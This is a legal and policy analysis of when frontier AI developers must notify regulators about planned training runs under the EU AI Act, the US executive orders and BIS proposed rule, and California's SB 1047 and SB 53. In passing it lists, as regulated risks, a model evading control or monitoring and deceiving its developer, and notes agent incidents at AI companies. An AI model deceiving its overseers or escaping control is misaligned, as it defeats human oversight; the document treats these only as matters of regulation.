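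The exclusion of pre-market models is a larger source of uncertainty. If a company's lawyers are right that the Act covers only models on the market, Article 55 applies from release, so the developer in the example could pass day 30 without any new obligation. Early notice would then give the Commission months of warning about a model it could not yet supervise.

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories have to submit a Safety and Security Framework (Measure 1.4) and a Model Report (Measure 7.7). The European Commission lists both separately from the notification, so a signatory that has notified still has to send them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

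The duty to notify comes from the Act itself, so it also applies to companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. These companies must explain to the AI Office how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

Article 52(2) lets a provider contest the presumption by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks.

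The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider. The most direct argument is that the model does not or will not have high-impact capabilities, which the provider should support with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises including any other information relevant to capabilities, such as the architecture, number of parameters, data selection, and tools the model will use. The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Planned or existing safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards a model that is dangerous without them as a systemic-risk model whose provider is managing the risk.

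A developer that notifies before training has little evidence to support this case. It has no model to test, and its benchmark forecasts depend largely on the same planned compute that created the presumption. It must submit its arguments with the notification, which is due within two weeks, so a developer that waited for its first benchmark results would probably miss the deadline.

A developer that notifies early may also find it harder to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, because the Commission makes that comparison "at the time of notification". Leading models usually improve during the months a run takes, so a model that will be unremarkable when it is finished may still look advanced beside the models on the market when its developer filed the notice.

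If the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider has no obvious way to try again with real results. Article 52(5) allows a provider to request reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated the model on its own initiative under Article 52(4), not if the provider's own notice led to the classification. The article does not forbid the Commission from reconsidering, but it gives such a provider no express right to ask.

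One advantage of presenting arguments before training is that a developer could receive a favorable decision before the model reaches 10^25 FLOP, and would then never come under Article 55. Presenting arguments doesn't suspend a provider's duties, and a successful provider is free of them only once it learns of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the Commission may not decide in time.

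Models only slightly above the threshold probably have the best chance, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP while its competitors train with ten times as much could argue from the compute figures alone that its model will not match theirs. Such cases should become more common as the leading models use more compute, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which it can do by delegated act.

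Even after a decision in its favor, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it becomes known that they will. If the decision relied on forecasts, a model that turns out more capable than forecast would be such a change. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model separately.

### What happens to a provider that does not notify

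If a provider does not notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model, the Commission may designate it after learning of the model. The Commission interprets the provider's other duties as applying from the moment the model met the condition, even if the designation comes a year later. By contrast, when the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold because of its capabilities or impact, the duties begin only once it has informed the provider.

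Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with turnover of €20 billion.

These penalties work better against a developer that never notifies than one that notifies late. Suppose the developer in the table first notifies the Commission on day 30, when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. It has missed the deadline for early notice by several weeks. The Commission has no reason to designate the model, because it now knows about it, and the Article 55 duties have only just begun. A fine for the delay would be the only sanction. To impose one, the Commission would have to show when the developer knew its total compute, and the developer could dispute whether Article 52 applied to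 an unreleased model. So the duty to notify before the model crosses the threshold is harder to enforce than the duty to notify afterward.

### Practice so far

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers found the Commission's supervision "very cooperative" during the first year of the duty to notify, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

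There is little public information about how notification works in practice. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet, and there seems to be no public count of notifications. Even a complete list might not include models at the planning stage, because on the Commission's reading a model is not a systemic-risk model until it reaches 10^25 FLOP.

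Enforcement began in late August 2026 with requests for information. Mätzler dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55, so the AI Office must already have had some idea which companies those were, perhaps from their notifications.

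The Commission then turned to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials quoted in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

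None of the questions reported so far concerns a compute estimate or the date of a notification, so the meaning of "known" remains untested. Virkkunen said that requests for information were the usual first step and that formal investigations were also possible.

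## What did US federal reporting rules ask about planned training runs?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government, on an ongoing basis, what they were training and what they planned to train. An EU provider, by contrast, notifies the Commission when it learns that a particular model will cross the threshold. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and a rule setting a regular schedule for the US reports was proposed but apparently never finalized.

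### Intent to develop

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from "companies developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

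These companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" such models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the models' weights (their numerical parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

The word "potential" allowed the duty to apply before anyone could test what a model could do. "Demonstrating" is harder to interpret. It suggests outward signs of intent, such as a large chip order, so a company could have argued that an internal planning document did not demonstrate intent.

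The compute threshold did not fit this wording well. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to define which models were subject to reporting and, until then, to apply the duty to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If read literally, that phrase covers only completed training, as the same words do in SB 1047, so a company planning its first model of that size would have had nothing to report.

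The Commerce Department did not follow the literal reading. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. The department noted later that year that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so under the literal reading the duty would have applied to almost no one.

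The order used more forward-looking wording for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Secretary to propose rules under which a cloud company would report when a foreign person "transacts" with it to train a large model, provisionally defined as one that "requires" more than 10^26 operations and is trained on a very large cluster. The cloud company would have had to judge from what a customer ordered how much compute the run needed.

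### Quarterly notices and the six-month window

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches. The rule had no revenue threshold and could cover universities and research centres. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the technical thresholds at the time.

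Anyone covered would have had to email BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. The same requirement would have applied to anyone acquiring, or planning to acquire within six months, a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS intended to cover them in a separate survey.

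Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each had to cover the six months after its due date, so the 15 April notice would include everything planned until 15 October. Because these periods overlapped, a run planned well in advance would usually appear in two notices before it started.

The table shows when BIS would have first heard about four runs, assuming that each company reported on the due date.

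| Company makes the plan | Training starts | First notice due | Warning BIS would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 December | 15 July | About four and a half months |
| 1 March | 1 September | 15 April | About four and a half months |
| 1 May | 1 August | 15 July | 17 days |
| 1 May | 1 June | 15 July | None; training began six weeks earlier |

The first company would not have had to report its December run in April, because the run was more than six months away. The last company would have complied fully even though it reported after training began. A plan made at least three months ahead would always have reached BIS before training began, because a quarterly reporting date would have fallen in between.

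The notice only had to identify the planned activities. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. They would have covered the subjects in the order and any other information about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security. BIS could return an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days and ask for clarification within seven. For the run in the third row, the detailed answers could therefore have arrived after training had started.

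After a company had reported once, it had to email BIS to confirm any of the next seven quarters in which it had nothing to report. A company that reported a plan on 15 April 2025 and cancelled it in May would have had to send a confirmation every quarter from July 2025 to January 2027. The confirmations would have been short, but they gave a company that was unsure whether an idea counted as a plan some reason not to report it.

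The proposal also changed what the threshold measured, from the compute used to train a model, which was the order's interim test, to the compute used in "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. It defined a training run as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be over the threshold if the two stages counted as one run, but neither stage would be reportable if they counted as separate runs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, complained that the definition was unclear and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that companies would not have to report (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024).

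### When does an idea become a plan?

The proposal defined a dozen terms, including "knowledge", which the reporting provisions never used, but it did not define "plan". Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked BIS to specify when a project or idea counted as "planned". It said that a startup in the early stages of internal development, or a company without the resources to carry out its plan, might not think to inform BIS. Mozilla expected a clearer definition to improve compliance and spare BIS unnecessary notices.

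How much warning the government received would have depended largely on when a plan counted as existing. If a plan existed from the infrastructure stage, typically at least three months before training, BIS would have heard about nearly every run before it began. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies commit their chips at most two weeks before training. If a plan existed only from that point, and start dates are spread evenly over the year, a quarterly date would fall between the plan and the start of training for only about 15% of runs (14 days out of 91). BIS would have learned of the rest after training had started.

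The earlier reading fits the text better. BIS explained that reportable activities included "having the intent to develop within the next six months", and a six-month window would have little purpose if plans counted only two weeks ahead. But compute estimates are rough at the infrastructure stage, and the proposal didn't set a margin of error or a minimum probability of exceeding 10^26 operations. A company that estimated its run would use 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations would have had to decide for itself whether it "planned" a reportable run.

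Mozilla also pointed out that in an open-source project it may be unclear who has the plan. An American programmer who contributes in their free time may not know who started the project or what its plans are, and probably has no control over them. The proposal could count any group of people "organized in some manner" as a company, but BIS did not explain which members of a loose international project would have to report its plans.

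### Too often or not often enough

BIS estimated that the survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Three business groups replied that this was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) listed the staff who would have to contribute, including lawyers and the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customers' compute needs. The Chamber wanted annual reports only. CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) asked for reports once or twice a year, SIIA in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

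All three asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported and was still using. CCIA proposed that the company only confirm that the cluster was still in operation. BIS's explanation of the proposal allowed a simple notification when nothing had changed, but the draft regulation provided only for confirming that there were no reportable activities at all.

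None of the three suggested lengthening the six-month window to make up for less frequent reports. With a single report each April, a company could decide in June to train from November to March, and BIS would first learn of the run after it ended. Reports every six months would have left no gap between windows, but a company that planned a run just after a due date could still have trained for months before the next report.

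Two non-profit organisations thought that quarterly reports could be too slow. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) defined unforeseen behaviour as dual-use capabilities that no one would reasonably have expected from the planned activities. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that BIS request extra reports between the quarterly dates because it might otherwise miss rapid breakthroughs.

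The Future of Life Institute also calculated that a cluster at the proposal's threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a model with 10^26 operations in 11 days. That assumes the chips run at full speed. At 30% utilisation the run would take about 39 days, which still fits between two quarterly dates. BIS would still have had some warning, because the company would have had to report acquiring the cluster.

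The Institute also asked that the first round of notices describe everything a company had done so far, along with its safety and security measures, because a list of recent and planned activities would mean little without that background.

### Reporting without permission

The proposal would not have required a company to get BIS's approval for a planned run it had reported, or to delay training until BIS had replied or finished asking questions. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) noted that the proposal did not itself restrict the activities it covered, though the information collected could lead to further regulation.

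The proposal's legal basis helps explain this design. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS said it needed to know how many companies were developing these models or planned to, partly so the government could decide whether to stimulate their development. It also wanted to judge whether the models were safe and secure enough for military suppliers to use. Both purposes require up-to-date information about the industry, which a single notice for each model would not provide.

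The public would have seen little of this, because the Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. CCIA and SIIA were more worried about theft than publication, and objected to sending sensitive information by email. SIIA proposed an online portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software companies.

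### Revocation and a voluntary successor

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The proposed rule had cited the order as part of its authority. BIS does not appear to have published a final version or a formal withdrawal. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could presumably order a similar survey without a new law.

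In 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its aim as expanding voluntary national-security oversight without formal licensing. According to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, the order calls for a framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model "under development" is a "covered frontier model". They could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.

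Those 30 days are tied to the planned release, by which time the model already exists. A developer could consult the government earlier, during training, but would choose whether and when to do so. The order also bars interpreting its provisions on this framework as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. That wording would not obviously rule out the reporting that BIS proposed in 2024, which was mandatory but did not require developers to get permission.

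## What would California's SB 1047 have required before training began?

SB 1047 would have required a developer in California to have security measures, a written safety plan and a way to shut down a large enough model before training it. Under the EU's Article 52 and the proposed BIS rule, by contrast, a developer only has to tell the government about a planned training run and can start without waiting for a reply. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, and the Senate approved the final text the next day.

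### Duties before training and duties before use

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) imposes some duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model" and others before the developer releases the model or uses it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Both sets aim to prevent "critical harm", which includes mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage.

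| Subject | Before initial training | Before release or wider internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Reasonable cybersecurity, including against sophisticated attackers | Reasonable care to put in place safeguards against critical harm |
| Control | The ability to promptly shut down training and every copy the developer controls | Reasonable care to make harmful actions traceable to the model |
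| Testing | A written testing procedure | An assessment of whether the model could cause critical harm, with records that let others repeat the tests |
| Disclosure | Publish a redacted safety and security protocol and send it to the Attorney General | A signed statement of compliance, due up to 30 days after first use or release |
| Prohibition | None based on the model's expected danger | No use or release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

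The main document the bill would have required was a safety and security protocol, specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The protocol would also have had to explain how the tests would deal with later modifications of the model, when the developer would order a shutdown, and how it could change the protocol. The developer would have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance. It could have redacted the published copy to protect trade secrets, public safety or confidential information, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full version.

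A developer could not have finished everything on this list before training, because it includes an annual review of the protocol and a duty to publish material changes within 30 days. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the list as applying "prior to and during training", which seems the only workable reading.

The developer would not have needed the state's approval to start training, and would not have had to report its planned compute or start date. But *Guide to SB 1047*, a blog post by thezvi supporting the bill, argues that the public would know when companies were training these models. That is plausible for a company's first covered model, because the company would have had to publish a protocol. It is less certain for later models, because one protocol could manage the risks of several models, and the company would have had to republish it only after a material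 change.

Companies that rent out computing power would also have had duties before training. If a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's resources.

### The $100 million test

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The cost condition would probably have decided most cases. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.43 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. If the price of compute halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26.

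From 2027, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. thezvi was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by then, which would mean the agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it.

The final text used cloud prices at the start of training, but an earlier draft had the developer assess the cost "at the time of training", which could mean any day of a run lasting months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, contains the amendment that specified the start of training. With that change, a shift in prices during the run would not have affected whether the bill covered the model.

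Compute prices could change before training. Suppose a company budgets for 1.57 × 10^26 operations when 10^26 cost $70 million. Its planned compute costs about $110 million, so it prepares to comply. If prices fall by 20% before training starts, the run costs about $88 million and the bill doesn't apply. If prices rise instead, a company that budgeted $95 million could learn on the day training starts that it is covered and should already have a protocol in place. A careful company would therefore have had to prepare even if its budget was slightly below the $100 million threshold.

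The bill allowed for uncertainty by using the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Grammatically, this phrase qualifies only the cost. But the cost depends on how much compute the run uses, so a developer assessing it on the first day has to forecast the total. If it reasonably forecast $90 million and the run cost $105 million at the same prices, the developer could argue that the bill never covered the model. The 10^26 test had no such allowance, though at the prices above the dollar test was harder to meet. The bill also gave no margin of error like the Commission's 30%, so a court would have had to decide how wrong a reasonable assessment could be.

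### "Trained using" and a model that does not exist yet

The words "trained using" describe completed training, so they fit poorly with duties that start earlier. The definition of a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model" has the same problem. On a literal reading, nobody would have had to do anything on the first list.

A court would probably have rejected that reading. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a law with no effect, and the bill would have required them to interpret it broadly to achieve its purposes. The natural alternative is that "to train a covered model" means to train a model that will be covered once it is finished.

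The bill also left unclear whose expectation counts. Operators of computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer "intends" to train a covered model, but the bill used no such word for developers. If a company planned a run below the threshold and later extended it past the threshold, the Attorney General could have argued that the company broke the law on the first day of training. The company could have answered that it had no covered model to prepare for at that point. The bill had no procedure for such a developer to meet the pre-training requirements late.

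The wording also matters partway through a run. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights after 4 × 10^25 operations of a planned 1.5 × 10^26. The bill would have required developers to report the theft of a covered model's weights to the Attorney General within 72 hours, but read literally, it did not yet cover this model, so no report would have been due. Even the more generous reading of "to train a covered model" doesn't settle this, because the reporting duty applied to incidents affecting "the covered model", not to plans to train one.

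### How the duty changed between drafts

Under early drafts of SB 1047, a developer's duties before training would have depended much more on facts that emerge only afterwards. The developer would have had to forecast what the model would be able to do as well as how much compute it would use.

| Version | What the developer did before training | Did remaining risk bar the run? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Decided whether it could rule out dangerous abilities; if not, adopted security, shutdown and protocol measures | Yes |
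| Early June | Could claim an exemption for a model it expected to be no more capable than a safe one; otherwise adopted the measures | Yes |
| Mid-June, after committee amendments | Adopted the measures in every case | No, the ban applied to use and release |
| Final, August | Adopted the measures, under a looser legal standard | No, the ban applied to use and release |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, says the bill would originally have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer that could make this determination certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office,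 the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, the developer had to adopt security measures, a shutdown capability and a protocol, and test the model after training.

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22". The coalition argued that a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was safe, but could not train it until it had made the determination.

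The Senate committee replied that this misread the bill, which only required developers to determine whether they could make the finding. The committee expected that most could not, but those developers could still train their models if they adopted the safeguards.

The committee was right about the determination, but its reply did not address another clause in the same draft. Under that clause, a developer without a positive determination could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Good security might have reduced that risk enough for training to go ahead, but the developer would still have had to judge the danger of capabilities that nobody had measured. A wrong judgement could have made the training run itself unlawful.

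By June the determination had become an optional "limited duty exemption". A developer could claim it if the planned model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than either a model known to lack hazardous capabilities or another exempt model, and would be no more capable in general. A developer that made a good-faith error could correct it by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until the developer complied with the other duties.

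The Chamber repeated its catch-22 argument almost word for word. The argument was weaker this time, because a developer that couldn't support the claim didn't have to make it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted the argument anyway, describing the assessment as one that developers had to make before the model "exists". The committee also objected that it made little sense to exempt some models completely when the bill treated all models above the compute threshold as inherently risky.

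The committee's amendments removed the exemption and the clause about refraining from training. They replaced these with a ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would apply at a stage when the developer would have test results. The amendments also removed the procedure for correcting good-faith errors, which had covered mistakes about capabilities. The legislators did not write an equivalent for mistakes about compute.

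The bill was last amended in August, and thezvi says Anthropic was behind many of the changes. Under the June version, the developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk, and identify specific tests sufficient to show this. Under the final version, the protocol had to describe a testing procedure and protections that would meet a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. The developer would record the specific tests and their results later, before release. As thezvi points out, an exception for training and evaluation avoided a new circular requirement by letting the developer run the model for testing before completing the duties that depended on the tests.

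### The argument over acting early

Wiener's explanation of the threshold, which the Senate committee quoted, was mainly an argument for testing. He wrote that performance rises predictably with training compute and that the largest models at the time had probably used about 10^25 operations. Because tests of those models had shown warning signs, he considered it prudent to test models above 10^26 before deploying them. This is a reason for duties before release, but it doesn't explain why any should apply before training.

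SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections and a shutdown capability in place before training. Cybersecurity is one of the few precautions that Heim and Koessler would also require that early, because the weights can be stolen before the model is released. The Senate committee described the purpose of the security measures as preventing theft, misuse, and the accidental release or escape of the weights. The shutdown capability was needed before training because a full shutdown under the bill included stopping the training run itself.

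The committee also observed that the industry had already accepted some of these requirements. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased weights and test their systems before release. Those promises support the bill's security duty, but the companies did not promise to publish a safety protocol before each large training run.

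Opponents thought a developer couldn't sensibly plan for dangers it had not yet observed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction" and made them guard against every conceivable harm, including harm by third parties who later used the model. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that the March draft required developers to follow guidance and industry best practices that nobody had yet settled. It wanted the state to wait for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal body working on such standards, to finish.

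The Senate committee partly agreed, calling some of the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener promised to work on it. In the final text, the developer only had to consider such guidance. On the charge of speculation, the committee pointed to public warnings from industry leaders and prominent researchers. It also cited the Center for New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation will almost certainly come too late if it waits for concrete harm.

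Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download raised a separate objection to the early shutdown duty, since they can't switch off other people's copies. The Assembly committee's amendments limited the duty to copies the developer controls and let a developer build the shutdown into its hardware rather than into the model.

The final bill dealt with the objection about unknown abilities better than the March draft had. thezvi stresses that reasonable care never requires anyone to prove a model safe, and a developer could revise its protocol as it learned more. But the protocol still had to describe adequate protections for a model whose abilities the developer could only estimate. A company expecting a modest improvement might have written a plan too weak for the model it got, and it would have had to find this out in the assessment before release.

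### Penalties

The final bill would have imposed duties before training began, but the Attorney General could have sought a fine only if a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $15 million and $45 million for a model with $150 million of compute. The maximum therefore depended on achieved compute, although the duties depended on planned compute.

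A company that started a large run without a protocol would not have faced this fine if nothing went wrong. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, such as an order to write a protocol or stop training until there was one. In the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, harm or imminent risk was necessary for a court order but not for a fine. thezvi called the August change a big compromise and found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for after a large harm. But the change had an advantage for duties due before training, because a court order, unlike a later fine, can correct a missing protocol during the run.

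If the weights were stolen because of poor security, the Attorney General could probably have sought a fine even if the thief never used them, because the bill listed theft of property among the harms that could lead to one.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

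Newsom's veto message doesn't give the timing of the duties as a reason, and it doesn't mention the duties before training, the catch-22 argument or the cost calculation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". The bill's early duties arguably fit that description.

Newsom's criticism bears indirectly on timing. A law that depends on where and how people use a system can hardly apply before training, when a general-purpose model may have no settled use. He did not draw this conclusion himself.

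In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener rejected the suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised these points while there was still time to amend it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53.

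## Which duties wait until release under California's SB 53 and similar laws?

Under SB 53, only the report on a new or substantially modified model waits until release. The other duties fall due when a company starts training a large enough model, when an accident happens, or on a regular schedule. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53's wording into their own laws.

### Who is covered, and from which day

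The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a "frontier developer", meaning someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train it.

Coverage begins when a company has "initiated" training, and the compute it "intends" to use determines whether the run is large enough. A company that has ordered chips for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations therefore isn't covered until the first day of training, however firm its plans are. The EU's duty to notify can begin weeks or months earlier, because it depends on what the provider knows.

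Intention is a narrower test than what a provider "can reasonably foresee", the phrase in the European Commission's guidelines. If a developer sees only a 60% chance that later reinforcement learning will take its model past 10^26, it would be hard to show that the developer intends to exceed the threshold. It would probably become a frontier developer when it approved the extra training. SB 53 doesn't require a company to estimate its compute or tell the state when it becomes a frontier developer, and it gives no counting method or margin of error.

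Some summaries omit the clause about intended compute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shortens New York's identical definition the same way. Without that clause, it is unclear whether a model that has used 1% of its planned compute counts.

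The clause solves only part of SB 1047's problem with models that don't exist yet. A "frontier model" is still one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and several duties concern the developer's "frontier models". On a strict reading, a company partway through its first large training run is a frontier developer without a frontier model. If someone stole the weights then and the theft led to an injury, the company could argue, as it could have under SB 1047, that it had no incident to report. The act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state answer that argument.

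The extra duties of a "large frontier developer" depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2026 therefore doesn't count as large until January 2027. Revenue from the whole corporate group is included, so a laboratory with little income of its own can be large from the first day of its first qualifying run if it belongs to a big technology group.

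### What falls due before release

| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; an anonymous internal channel is required only of large ones | From the day the company is covered |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | At any time |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large | Continuously, with a yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
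| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Publish a transparency report | All; large ones must include more | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model |

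The framework covers catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or evading control. The act gives no grace period for a first framework, so a large company has to write one while it is still planning its first qualifying run.

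Much of the required content concerns unreleased models. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights, how it manages risk from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively" or specify the safeguards.

A company sets much of its own timing in its framework, because failing to follow the framework is a violation. A company that promises to test every model halfway through pre-training has to do so, but SB 53 adds no earlier test if the company promises only to test before release. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, called this a "very light-touch approach" under which developers explain whether and how they manage these risks.

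The duty to send summaries on internal use also depends on the company's framework. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but that wording doesn't itself require an assessment. If a company's framework provided for a single assessment of each model at the end of training, the company would have only that one to summarise. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the Office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

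An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose assessments of models they use internally. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this requirement was removed to meet opponents' concerns. The state now receives summaries of the assessments confidentially, and they are exempt from public records requests. The public may therefore learn nothing under SB 53 about a particular model until its developer deploys it.

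Incident reports don't depend on release, but few incidents qualify. SB 53 lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

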